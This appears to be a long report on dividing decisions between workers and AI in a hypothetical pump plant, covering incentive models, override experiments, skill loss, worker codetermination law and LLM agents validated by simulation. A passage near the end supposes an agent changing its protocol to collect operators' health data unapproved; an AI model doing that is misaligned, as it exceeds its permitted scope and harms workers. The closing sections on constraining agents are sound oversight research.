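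Returning a decision to a person must also be easy enough that people do it. In a simulation, *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) raised the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 of the model's units. People then spent less time in control, and incidents rose from 5.05 to 6.20 in runs that began with the AI in charge. The simulation can't show how large the effect would be in a real plant, but the mechanism is believable. If management had dismantled the inspector's bench and moved him to another line, the line leader would put up with a failing model for longer.

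### When authority changes effort

The comparison so far has treated each party's error rate as fixed. But a person's error rate depends partly on how much effort they put into gathering information, and they may put in less if someone else will decide anyway.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model this problem economically in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal has an agent who can find out what the options are worth, but here the principal can also give the decision to an AI. The AI's choice is better aligned with what the principal wants, but the agent needs a reason to put effort into learning about the options, so the principal has to weigh the AI's better alignment against the agent's effort. They show that a principal who wants the agent's effort is more likely to give the agent authority, invest less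 in the AI's reliability and adopt an AI that may be biased.

A simplified example shows how these results can arise. Suppose software looks for a better machine setting and finds one 80% of the time. Its setting is worth €100 to the plant and €5 to the operator, whose shift becomes a little easier. If the operator investigates for himself, he finds a setting 60% of the time, worth €90 to the plant and €10 to him. Investigating takes effort equivalent to a €2 loss for him. If neither finds anything, the machine stays as it is and nobody gains.

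When the software makes the decision, the plant uses the operator's setting only in the 20% of cases where the software has found nothing. Investigating would earn him 0.2 × 0.6 × €10 = €1.20, less than the €2 it costs him, so he doesn't investigate. The plant gets 0.8 × €100 = €80 on average.

When the operator is in charge, he uses his own setting if he finds one and the software's if he doesn't. Investigating raises his average gain from €4 to €7.60, so it is worth the effort. The plant gets 0.6 × €90 from his settings and 0.4 × 0.8 × €100 from the software's, or €86 in all. This is more than it gets with the software in charge, even though the software succeeds more often and its settings are worth more. The software should get the decision only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time.

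If management keeps the software in charge but buys a version that succeeds only 65% of the time, the operator's setting counts in 35% of cases. Investigating then earns him €2.10, so he starts doing it again. The plant gets €83.90, more than it got from the better software. Bias can also give the operator more reason to investigate. If he has the authority but the software's settings are worth nothing to him, investigating gains him €6 instead of €3.60.

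Instead of buying bad software on purpose, management could ask the operator to write down his own setting before he sees the software's. But the concern behind the model, that people will "fall asleep at the wheel" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2020), is realistic. Two later models reach similar results. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), help from an unreliable AI can lower output because people cut their effort by more than the AI contributes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds that a more capable AI need not improve quality, because workers may change how much they delegate and check. All three models are theoretical, so they show what can happen but not how often. The effect should be weakest for decisions that leave little to investigate, such as rejecting a part in a second, and stronger for machine settings and schedules.

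Management might prefer to keep the AI in charge and pay people to stay attentive. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, proves that this gets ever more expensive as the AI improves if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final result. Suppose an inspector values the effort of checking a verdict at €0.10, and a check catches 80% of the model's errors. If the model is wrong about 5% of housings, a check corrects a verdict 4% of the time, so he needs a bonus of at least €2.50 per correct verdict to make checking worthwhile. If the model is wrong about 0.5% of housings, he needs at least €25. Paying him for each planted defect he catches would avoid the problem, because the factory controls how many defects it plants.

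Bonuses can also make people rely on AI too little. In an experiment reported in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a bonus for solving tasks oneself reduced reliance on the AI where people were better than it, as intended. But where the AI was better, reliance also fell, from 0.73 to 0.30. Some participants said they solved tasks themselves just to get the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI. A bonus tied to how much a person's input was worth on each task reduced this reliance less, to 0.52.

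### What happens when people override

Field experiments show how people use the power to override software that is usually right.

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied Alibaba warehouses where an algorithm prescribed which box to use for an order and how to pack it. Packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, and on the whole this made packing slower. According to the paper, they did so either because they knew something the algorithm didn't and had a better solution, or because they were unable or unwilling to follow a complicated instruction exactly.

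The researchers left the choice with the packers and wrote a new algorithm that predicts when a packer is likely to switch to a larger box. According to Olin Business School, it assigns those packages a larger box from the start, which may use more material but saves more by reducing delays. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The old algorithm had accounted for how well an order filled its box but not for how hard it was to pack, so some of the packers' "errors" were evidence that the software's goal was too narrow.

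The second experiment, reported in Kesavan and Kushwaha's (2020) *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, directly compared decisions by software and merchants at a car parts retailer. The software flagged products for removal from particular stores, and merchants could overrule it and keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the software in about 15% of the stores concerned, chosen at random, and the merchant in the rest.

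The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. The losses came from mature and declining products. This is probably because a new product has little sales history for the software to use, while a merchant may have heard from garages that demand is coming. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, is consistent with this explanation. Managers there improved forecasts when data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but could make forecasts worse when they were under pressure from other people or had the wrong incentives.

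The size of an override may also indicate whether it will help. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) cites a 2009 analysis of forecasts at four supply-chain companies, in which small adjustments by people tended to reduce accuracy and large ones tended to improve it. Someone who makes a large change often knows a particular fact, such as a cancelled order, whereas small changes may just be tinkering. The pump plant could ask the line leader for a one-line reason whenever she reorders the queue. She could easily give one when she has a reason, and the engineers would get a list of facts the scheduling agent lacks.

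People also override AI advice for reasons unrelated to the decision, such as how following it makes them look. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants followed an AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less often when their image was at stake. They knew the AI was 85% accurate, and the answers they substituted were right only about a quarter of the time. Others fail to override when they should. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

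It is unclear how far this applies to factories, where a wrong override can break a tool or delay a whole line. The circuit-board inspectors whom Senoner and colleagues tested overruled most of the AI's errors, but they judged photographs in an experiment lasting about half an hour. Evidence from production planning is more anecdotal. In INFORMS's *Getting to the Obvious Answer the Hard Way*, a practitioner describes how planners accepted an optimisation model only if it respected all their existing rules. Some rules reflected physical limits, such as line speed or the number of people available. Others were "ghost constraints", left over from conditions that no longer existed, or old political compromises. How firmly the planners believed in a rule did not show which kind it was. A plant might find out through a trial like the car-parts retailer's, by dropping one rule for a random selection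 of low-risk orders and seeing what went wrong.

### Skills lost through disuse

In the 1951 report, Fitts and his co-authors also warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some of his skill in flying by hand, and they urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor automatic machines and take over when the machines fail. The list of abilities doesn't reflect these warnings, and the arrangement that Bainbridge (1983) calls "classic" in *Ironies of Automation* still leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions.

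Recent experiments point to a similar problem with AI. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues found that people who had worked with AI performed worse once the researchers took it away. Even a moderate decline in a factory inspector's skill would distort the cost comparison, though this finding doesn't show how quickly that skill declines.

Suppose that after two years of leaving inspection to the vision model, the inspector misses 30% of defects instead of 15%. His cost per 1,000 housings rises from €1,396 to €2,596. The model is now cheaper until its own miss rate reaches about 27.6%, more than twice the earlier limit. If a new material pushes that rate to 20%, the model costs €1,992 and keeps the decision, although the inspector would have cost €596 less at his earlier miss rate. The plant would be applying the performance principle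 correctly, but the model would come out ahead only because giving it the decision had weakened the inspector's skill.

Practice can prevent this, but if the inspector judges 100 of every 1,000 housings, the plant gives up a tenth of the model's €604 advantage, or about €60. When he has to take over, his retained skill saves €1,200 per 1,000 housings, so practice pays if he has to take over for more than about one housing in twenty. Those 100 housings would contain only two defects on average, so the plant should add some housings with known defects and tell him afterwards which he missed. It could also have the model check his verdicts before anything ships, so that the plant would lose little more than his time.

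The calculation depends on how often the plant will need him, which is unknown. A manager under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to assume that it never will, because dropping the practice saves money this month, while the loss appears only when the model fails.

### When people disagree about "better"

The plant could agree on what counts as a mistake with rejected parts, but that is harder with the pace of the line. Suppose the scheduling agent sets 60 housings an hour and the operator would choose 54. At a profit of €5 per housing, the slower pace costs the plant €30 an hour, while the faster pace leaves the operator with an aching back. If the plant puts the cost of that strain at €20 an hour, the scheduling agent decides better, but at €40 the operator does. More data could show how much his back aches, but not how many euros the plant should count it as.

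Software often settles such a question by leaving it out. An agent that minimises late orders gives strain zero weight, even if nobody chose that weight. The software may also lack information about the people. The newsletter Shopifreaks, in *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, reports that managers were bypassing a staffing system. One of them asked whether it understood that a tall, heavy man is better at a certain job than a small woman of 67. The report is second-hand, but the gap is plausible, because software that assigns tasks by headcount treats the two as interchangeable.

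Managers can also change how a pace affects workers in practice. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers under algorithmic management, workers said managers amplified or softened the algorithm's influence, depending on how they handled gaps in the data. If the operator's rate drops because a fixture jammed, one manager will correct the record and another will let it stand. A test of whether the algorithm sets a better pace than the operator does would therefore partly reflect how the manager handles the records.

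Taking the decision away from the operator may do harm that the output figures don't measure. *From Automation to Augmentation* cites a study of AI-augmented manufacturing in which the strongest predictor of workers' psychological wellbeing, and of whether they stayed engaged with the AI tools, was how much they felt they could influence the AI's decisions. This is a correlation, and workers may feel more influential because they are contented. But if influence does keep workers engaged, it also protects their willingness to notice and report things, and the plant would lose some of that willingness if the software made every decision about pace.

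The plant could split the decision according to who has the relevant information. The scheduling agent has the queue data, so it would calculate the slowest pace that gets every order out on time. The operator knows how his back feels, so he would choose any pace between that one and a maximum set by a safety engineer. On most days, the orders would go out on time at a pace he can bear. When even the slowest acceptable pace is too fast for him, someone has to choose between meeting the deadline and protecting the operator. He may claim a say in that choice whether or not he would set the pace better than the software, and comparing their error rates can't settle his claim.

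## Workers' say over machines and over their own tasks

The operator's claim over the pace of the line rests on the principle that people should have a say in decisions that govern their own work, and should not lose it for a small gain in performance. Having a say can mean being consulted, being able to refuse, or making the decision oneself. This principle can conflict with the principle of giving each decision to whoever decides best, but it doesn't always. For example, if the operator picks better machine settings than the software, he should choose them under both principles.

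The argument for giving workers a say has three premises: control over one's work is good for health, people who bear a risk should have a voice in it, and workers know things that are missing from the data.

### Health, risk and knowledge

The usual starting point on health is a model that the American sociologist Robert Karasek published in 1979. It describes a job by its demands (how much work there is and how fast it has to go) and its decision latitude (how far the worker can decide how to do it and use his skills). Together they give four kinds of job, shown here with examples from the pump plant:

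| | Low latitude | High latitude |
|---|---|---|
| High demands | "High strain": 60 housings an hour, in an order the screen dictates | "Active": 60 an hour, in an order the operator chooses |
| Low demands | "Passive": watching the cobot and acknowledging alarms | "Low strain": 40 an hour, in an order he chooses |

Karasek tested the model on surveys of workers in Sweden and the United States and found the most exhaustion and depression in high-strain jobs. He concluded that employers could improve mental health by giving workers more latitude, without reducing the workload. In 2012, Kivimäki and colleagues pooled 13 European cohort studies with nearly 200,000 people and found that those in high-strain jobs were also about 23% more likely to develop coronary heart disease.

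People with more control at work also tend to have more money and education, which protect health by themselves. Researchers can adjust for these differences, though never perfectly. Deciding is also work, so giving a busy operator more decisions can increase the demands on him along with his latitude. Experiments with robots support this, but a plant can reduce his other work to compensate. The health evidence concerns control over a whole job across many years. It supports giving the operator some real choices in his shift, but doesn't show whether the sorting gate should be one of them.

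The argument from risk is that operators should, in fairness, have a say in a cobot's speed because a bad setting could injure them, while the owners would lose only money. Suppose a faster setting raises output by 5% and doubles the yearly chance of a hand injury from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. An engineer is the right person to estimate those figures, just as she is the right person to calculate how much a crane can lift. But her training doesn't qualify her to decide whether the extra output justifies the risk to operators, especially since other people would get the benefit.

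A software update can change an operator's risk after he has signed his contract, and he might lose his seniority by leaving. Either would weaken an employer's argument that he accepted the risk when he took the job and is paid for it. Bearing a risk entitles him to a say, but not always to the final decision, because the patients who depend on the hospital's pump also bear a risk.

As for knowledge, the packers in Alibaba's warehouses knew which boxes were awkward to fill, which the algorithm didn't account for. Management could collect such knowledge and still leave the decision to the software, as Alibaba in effect did. But workers may be less forthcoming if they expect their tips to be used to speed them up, and some of what they know is hard to write down. This premise also supports the principle less than it first appears to, because if the operator's knowledge makes his decisions better,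 he should get them on grounds of performance anyway. Where the software is slightly better even after counting what he knows, the case for letting him decide has to rest on health and fairness.

### Experiments on who assigns the tasks

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) found, contrary to their expectations, that people did not want this control when they worked with a robot. They recruited 24 people around a university campus to build a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. The work was to fetch, inspect and assemble eight kits of parts, and the robot could only fetch.

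Each participant worked under three arrangements, in varying order. In one the participant assigned every task, in another the participant picked their own tasks and the robot divided the rest, and in the third the robot assigned everything. The robot always worked out the sequence. The average times, in seconds, were:

| Who assigned the tasks | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |
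| The participant (own tasks) and the robot (the rest) | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| The participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |

The gap in planning time would matter little in a plant that plans once a shift, since 285 seconds is about 1% of eight hours. The 8% to 12% gap in assembly time would recur with every batch. Participants were planning for the first time, though, and might have improved with practice.

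They also said they would be more willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks. One called planning for three "a headache". Another disagreed: "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers."

A second experiment replaced the robot with a human co-leader, who pretended to plan with pen and paper while the same algorithm did the work. Who assigned the tasks now made much less difference to people's satisfaction. So participants in the first experiment may have been pleased more by the robot's competence than by giving up control. Gombolay and colleagues nevertheless recommend giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team. This extrapolates a long way from 90-minute sessions with students and young professionals. The researchers acknowledge that no robot was threatening these participants' jobs.

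An online experiment five years later suggested otherwise. Its 151 participants imagined making lollipops alongside a robot that could do seven of the eight steps. Either the robot, a management unit or the participant divided the steps. People who divided the steps themselves felt more autonomy and were more satisfied with the process and the resulting division. They were also more satisfied with the day's output, although everyone was told the same figure of 10,000 lollipops. Whether the robot or management decided for them made no measurable difference. About 40% of those in the robot's group thought, arguably more accurately, that the company had made the decision.

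Participants in that experiment did none of the work, so it can't show what people would choose after an hour of doing it. In a study by Tausch, Peifer and colleagues (2022), published in *Human–robot interaction*, 87 participants made goods with a real robot. Either a support system assigned the tasks, the system proposed an assignment that the participant could revise, or the participant decided. Deciding for themselves gave participants more autonomy and control over the process but also took more mental effort. Satisfaction with the process appeared lower when participants had no influence.

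In *An Empirical Study on Workers' Preferences in Human–Robot Task Assignment*, Schmidbauer, Zafari and colleagues (2023) tested 25 experienced factory workers on an assembly job from a maker of electronic devices. The workers preferred to divide the tasks between themselves and a cobot rather than follow a predetermined division. They tended to give the cobot manual tasks and keep cognitive ones, such as checking. EAPRIL's *Learning task sharing in human robot interaction* (2022), a summary of the same research, adds that the workers felt more in control and more competent when they decided who did what.

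Workload complicates this. In another experiment, published in 2022, 21 people from the pharmaceutical industry solved puzzles on a laptop while supervising a robot that assembled injection devices. Some devices needed testing, which either the person or the robot could do. In one session the person chose which devices to test and who would test them, and in the other the robot's software chose.

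When people decided how to divide the tests with the robot, those with easy puzzles did more tests by hand than the software assigned them. This helped the robot, but they finished fewer puzzles. Those with hard puzzles did fewer tests by hand and finished no more puzzles. Both groups felt that deciding for themselves was more work. Eleven people preferred to decide and 10 preferred to leave it to the robot, and people tended to prefer whichever arrangement had let them finish more puzzles with less effort. The software always assigned half of the tests to the person, so the experiment compared people's decisions with a fixed rule rather than with a more sophisticated scheduler.

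Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) reports an experiment in which 27 participants assembled gearboxes with a robot. The robot's speed was fixed, adjusted automatically to how close the person was, or changed when the person pressed a button. Production was fastest with the self-adjusting robot, and participants were more absorbed in the task (a state called "flow"). The buttons gave participants more autonomy and placed higher demands on them. The study had few participants and no hypotheses fixed beforehand, so these findings need further study.

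In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), participants could tell a robot in ordinary speech which part of a figure to work on. All but two preferred this to having the system divide the work, and they said they felt more in control and found the robot more predictable.

### Why the results differ

Schmidbauer and colleagues' explanation is that earlier studies tested students and people from campus, who may never work with a cobot. That can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of the people in the lollipop experiment were students, and they liked deciding for themselves, while the pharmaceutical staff were split.

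What people had to give up for control probably matters more. The Lego builders were told to work fast, and the planning was hard, with deadlines, shared stations and three team members who worked at different speeds. Giving up control made their team faster and spared them the planning. In the lollipop experiment, control took a few clicks and no output depended on it. The same person could sensibly give up control in the first experiment and want it in the second.

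The alternative to choosing for oneself also differed in quality. The Lego robot timed its plan to each participant's speed, measured in a practice round, while the electronics workers compared their own choices with a division of tasks fixed in advance. People may object less to a machine's plan when it is tailored to them.

Karasek's claim is about years of work, so none of this tests it. The Lego session lasted an hour and a half and the one with the injection devices about an hour, too short for anyone to become bored or ill from the tasks the robot gave them. There is little research on the subject in general. *From Automation to Augmentation* reviewed 120 papers on human-centric work with AI, of which 14 directly address who has the authority to decide, while 87 address workers' psychological wellbeing.

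The results support letting people at the pump plant hand a decision over to the scheduling agent and take it back. An operator has a say if he asks the agent to plan his shift because he finds planning tedious, but not if his manager hands the planning to the agent after reading that people enjoy being scheduled by robots. Several Lego builders proposed a similar arrangement, in which the robot assigns the tasks and people can override it when they are bored or overwhelmed. At the plant, the agent could draft the day's tasks and let the operators swap them until a deadline, so that the plan is settled before the shift starts.

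The plant would have to watch for people who take on too much. The Lego builders gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot would have given them. Participants who directed the robot by voice did 8.7 activities on average, compared with seven when the system split the work evenly. They may have been enthusiastic because the robot was new to them, or they may have underestimated how long their own tasks would take, a common habit and the explanation Gombolay and colleagues suggest. Showing operators the expected hours next to the tasks they pick would be a simple precaution.

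### Whether to bring in the machine at all

Choosing among tasks gives workers little power if somebody else has already decided what the machine does, what it records and how many people the line needs. Individual workers seldom influence those decisions, so it matters what they can do collectively.

Germany has some of the more developed law on workers' say over machines. Employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, whose powers under the Works Constitution Act vary by type of decision. Its strongest relevant power is over technical devices "designed to" monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which the employer may not introduce or use without the council's agreement. If the council and employer can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

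The courts have read "designed to" broadly, so a device qualifies if it can monitor workers, whatever the employer intends. This covers much factory software. If the pump plant is in Germany, the fatigue wristband clearly qualifies. So does the scheduling agent if it logs how long each operator takes, and the vision model if it stores which inspector overruled it and when. The council could accept the vision model on condition that the plant deletes the names after a day or never uses the records in a dismissal.

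The council has much less say over whether the employer buys another robot. The employer has to inform it in good time about planned equipment and work processes, including the use of AI, and discuss the effects on employees. Management can then buy the robot. If the change could substantially disadvantage the workforce, a larger company also has to negotiate over how to carry it out and how to compensate the employees who lose out.

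People can make little use of a right to negotiate if they can't tell what the software does. Since 2021 the Act has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, so the council no longer has to prove that it needs one. The employer pays, but the two sides still have to agree on the person and the fee. Such an expert could find out whether the scheduling agent's award rule gives any weight to physical strain, which an operator couldn't tell from the screen.

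Under the monitoring rule, the council's power depends on whether a system can record what employees do, not on how much it changes their work. If a cobot took over the most interesting half of an operator's job but collected no personal data, the council could have only a right to be consulted. A spreadsheet that logs user names may need the council's consent even if it barely affects their work. In 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, partly because the employer had no access to the records of that use.

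*From Industry 4.0 to Industry 5.0* (2024) is the first response to the Commission's vision from IndustriAll Europe, the European federation of unions in manufacturing, mining and energy. The federation reads Industry 5.0 as putting "workers in control of machines (and not vice versa)", a much stronger position than anything the Commission wrote about who decides. It calls for industrial democracy, in which workers and local communities count as crucial stakeholders in company decisions. Like the European Economic and Social Committee, it fears that digital systems will reduce workers' autonomy. It also expects closer surveillance and a split between well-paid jobs in industry and badly paid ones in related services.

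In a summary of its later position paper, IndustriAll Europe calls the principle "human-in-command". To put it into practice, the federation asks for transparency, training, participation in decisions and stronger collective bargaining.

However, "human-in-command" does not specify which human is in command. The term would still apply if a line leader commanded the scheduling agent and the agent commanded the operator. The 2024 brief's only company example is Schneider Electric. It describes how the company's robots save energy, cut waste and protect workers' safety, but mentions no decision that its workers make. The brief ends with a list of open questions, including what Industry 5.0 looks like in workplaces. Bargaining could settle that question plant by plant, which may be why IndustriAll Europe concentrates on the process. Workers in a plant without a union or a works council would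 get little from it.

### Decisions about a worker by software alone

The law limits software's power to make decisions by itself that seriously affect workers, whether or not they have a union. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This clearly covers a dismissal but not the choice of the next housing, and it may or may not cover a bonus or a run of bad shifts.

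The right has exceptions, such as when the automated decision is necessary for a contract or the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually demand that a human step in, and can give their own view and contest the result. As well as an explanation, a worker gets someone who has to reconsider the decision, which the Commission's Industry 5.0 brief left out.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole. If the pump plant's software ranked the operators and a manager signed the dismissal of whoever came last, the plant could say that a person had decided. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the manager would have the formal authority and the software the real authority. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a 2023 case about credit scores, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to grant a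 loan. The same reasoning could apply to a ranking of operators, but the ruling doesn't settle how much checking a manager has to do.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is stricter. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account or end the contract, and the platform must explain the decision in writing and review it on request. Platforms also may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers people who work through digital labour platforms, such as couriers and drivers, so it does not protect the operator in the pump plant, even if the software that ranks him works the same way.

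Both laws concern decisions about a worker, such as whether he keeps his job, but neither gives him a say in decisions within the job, such as the order of his tasks.

### Employers' objections

Employers have reasonable objections, starting with cost. In the Lego experiment, assembly took about 8% longer when people picked their own tasks. A similar loss at the pump plant would cut output from 60 housings an hour to about 55, costing some €23 an hour at €5 profit per housing. An employer could fairly say that the machine is then more than "slightly" better at deciding. Figures from novices building Lego may not apply to the plant, but the principle still needs a limit, and its supporters rarely name one. The plant could set one by measuring how much output is lost over a month when operators choose, then agreeing with them on how much loss is acceptable. Letting operators choose may cost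 nothing when the orders leave some slack.

Another objection is that letting one worker choose tasks can leave others with harder work. If the operator always picks the light castings, a colleague gets the heavy ones. Gombolay and colleagues report that participants tended to monopolise the robot's time, although they acknowledge that inexperience may explain this. A scheduling agent could share out the heavy work more evenly than people would, because friendships would not influence its assignments. This is a good reason for workers to decide together on the rules for sharing tasks, but a weaker reason to leave the rules to management.

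Employers are also liable if an operator's choice injures a colleague or delays the hospital's pump. They can hardly accept that liability for decisions they cannot correct. This justifies limits on what the operator may choose, such as a maximum speed or a list of machines he has trained on. Within those limits, his choices create no more liability than the software's would.

The most practical complaint is that a works council that had to approve every update to the scheduling agent could delay a change for months, while a competitor installed the same software in a week. The council might also use its consent to bargain for something unrelated. German companies and councils often deal with this through framework agreements, which settle in advance what kinds of data a system may collect and what management may use them for. New versions that stay within those terms need no fresh negotiations.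 This works when people can describe the software's changes beforehand, but less well when a supplier retrains a model every few weeks, because neither the manager nor the council may know whether the new version still complies.

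## AI agents that plan and coordinate production

The scheduling agent in the pump plant has so far been an ordinary program with fixed rules that collects bids from the machines and picks a winner. If management replaces it with an AI agent built on a large language model (LLM), the new agent can also read an email from the hospital asking for its pumps a day early, request more castings from the foundry, and suggest an arrangement that no programmer had thought of.

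AI agents can also help diagnose faults. When the bores in the housings start to drift, a conventional alarm goes off at a set limit, and the operator has to find the cause. An AI agent can search the maintenance records, find that a technician replaced the coolant pump last week, and ask the maintenance team to check the pump first. When two orders compete, the software negotiating for them is no longer limited to exchanging finishing times. One order's agent could offer to give up machine C this morning in return for a scarce cutting tool in the afternoon.

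The software helps with cases that the plant's rules don't cover, but engineers can no longer list in advance everything it might propose.

### Thin and thick autonomy

Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, says software has "thin autonomy" if it makes its own choices within a protocol its designer has fixed, as in contract-net scheduling, where a machine's agent can only bid or decline. Software has "thick autonomy" if it can partly write, change or extend the protocol while the plant is running.

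When machine A broke down, the line leader had to think of splitting the job between machines B and C. An agent with thick autonomy could have proposed the split, but it would have needed to query each machine about how soon it could finish part of the order, and the protocol had no message for that.

Engineers made the older systems safe largely by limiting the protocol, but Zhang points out that this doesn't carry over to AI agents. A proof that a protocol never gets stuck covers only the messages that existed when somebody checked it. A changed protocol can also affect people who never agreed to it. If an agent started asking operators how tired they were so it could plan better, it would be collecting health data that the plant's works council had never discussed.

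Zhang, a mechanical engineer in New Zealand, uses the term "Agent Manufacturing" for plants coordinated mainly by the reasoning of AI agents. The agents must be able to accept goals in ordinary language, plan many steps ahead, operate machines and software, negotiate with one another and remember past events. People must be able to override and audit them. Software that turns a planner's sentence into one of twenty pre-coded actions would not qualify.

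A plant can give an AI agent different kinds of autonomy for different tasks. For example, it can let the agent devise any plan while building its machines to accept only a short list of commands, which gives the agent thick autonomy in planning and thin autonomy in execution.

### Five kinds of coordinating work

According to Zhang, earlier waves of automation left engineers, planners and line leaders to coordinate production, and AI agents are the first technology of the right type to take over this work. He calls the work "industrial cognition" and divides it into five kinds. The pump-plant examples in the table were added for this report.

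| Kind | What it involves | In the pump plant | Zhang's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive | Turning customers' needs, strategy and regulations into work the plant can do | Translating "for hospital use" into tolerances and a pressure test | AI does parts of it for familiar products |
| Allocative | Assigning work to machines and people over time | Resequencing orders | Older agents do parts of it within fixed protocols |
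| Diagnostic | Finding the causes of faults | Tracing porous castings to one foundry batch | AI does parts of it in restricted laboratory settings |
| Negotiative | Resolving conflicts between goals or parties | Agreeing a later date with a regular customer so that the hospital can go first | Current agents are weakest here |
| Governance | Setting goals, deciding how far to trust a system, auditing results | Deciding how much strain on operators an on-time order is worth | Should stay mainly human |

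These kinds of decision overlap in practice. An agent that puts one order ahead of another is allocating machine time. If it always favours customers whose contracts include late-delivery penalties, it is in effect setting a policy on who waits, which is governance. Management could formally reserve governance for people and still lose some of it to the agent through hundreds of small scheduling decisions.

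### Accountability as a reason for human governance

Zhang wants governance to stay mainly human "regardless of technical capability", to preserve accountability. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, quotes a similar argument from a 1979 IBM training manual, that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable.

Zhang states the argument only briefly. Spelled out, it might run like this:

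1. Somebody has to answer for the goals a plant pursues, which means explaining them, making good any harm and facing consequences for carelessness.
2. An AI system can't do any of this.

Therefore, people should make the governance decisions.

Both premises are plausible. Zhang also writes that agents can be "held accountable to objectives", but this seems to mean only that somebody can measure their results. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the premises require only that a person answer for the decision, and she can do that without having made it. A plant manager answers for a bad weld even if she has never welded. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)*, an executive at the software vendor Basware similarly says that whoever owns the process is accountable for it, and that an employee who reviews one exception is responsible only for the decision he is actually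 able to make.

Zhang could reply that it is fair to blame the manager only if she could have foreseen and prevented the harm. If one agent set the plant's goals, a second decided how far to trust the first, and a third audited them both, her only real decision would have been to switch them on. She would have authority and accountability in name only. This is a good reason to keep some real choices with people at the top, but it doesn't show that people must make every governance decision. An agent could draft a new defect threshold or gather evidence for an audit, as long as it wasn't auditing its own work and somebody had the time and knowledge to reject the draft.

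The words "regardless of technical capability" are the hardest to defend. Suppose an AI set the defect threshold so well that half as many pumps failed in hospitals. Patients would gain little from having a person to blame for a worse threshold, and the plant's insurance could compensate them either way. But no measurement can settle how much strain on the operator is acceptable to deliver an order on time, so an AI can't be better at finding the right answer. The people affected have to decide that among themselves, which is a stronger reason for human governance than accountability. It also gives workers a part in governance, while an argument from accountability could leave all of it to managers.

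### An agent proposes, a simulation tests, a controller executes

A plant can use an agent's ideas without letting it run the machines directly. In one design, the agent proposes an action, a digital twin (here, a running simulation of the plant) tests it, and conventional controllers carry it out if it passes. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built a system that can work this way for a simulated chemical plant making acetone. It deals with faults such as a failed pump or a leaking tank:

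1. Monitoring software compares 42 readings with the patterns of normal operation and flags anything unusual.
2. Other software forms hypotheses about the fault and looks up the equipment, limits and possible remedies connected with it.
3. An LLM proposes an action in a fixed format, for example starting the standby pump or reducing the flow of raw material.
4. A program checks that the plant can execute the command at all. The twin then simulates what would happen next. If the result is bad, the proposal goes back to the LLM with the reasons, and the LLM can revise it.
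5. An accepted proposal goes to the conventional controllers. The agent can ask them for a new target within set ranges or for a pump to start, but it can't move a valve by itself.
6. Safety interlocks, which trip automatically at fixed limits, override everything above them. The agent can't change those limits.

A simulation can catch bad proposals that a list of permitted commands would let through, although the list would be simpler. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control* gives the example of a temperature target that the cooling system can't reach because it is already running at full capacity. A rule-based check confirms that the equipment exists and the command is valid, but a simulation shows that the temperature wouldn't reach the target. *From Detection to Action* (2026) adds a time limit to a similar design. If the agents haven't found a safe plan by then, the safety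 system takes control.

Vyas and Mercangöz tested four LLMs on 20 fault scenarios and compared five approaches to validation, including no validation, the twin, fixed rules and a judgement by an LLM. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios, at an estimated loss of $399,000. With three of the LLMs, the validated versions cut this to 5 to 8 stops and recovered $209,000 to $265,000. None of the single actions tested could have kept the plant running in four loss-of-cooling scenarios, so 5 stops is close to the best result possible with one action at a time.

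The smallest LLM, Llama 3.2 3B, did much worse without help:

| Validation of Llama 3.2 3B's proposals | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Fixed rules | 7 |
| An LLM as judge | 15 |

Asking an LLM for a second opinion was no better than having no check. It may have been worse, but the difference of two stops could be chance. The fixed rules helped far more. A plant that buys a cheap model therefore shouldn't assume that another LLM will catch its mistakes.

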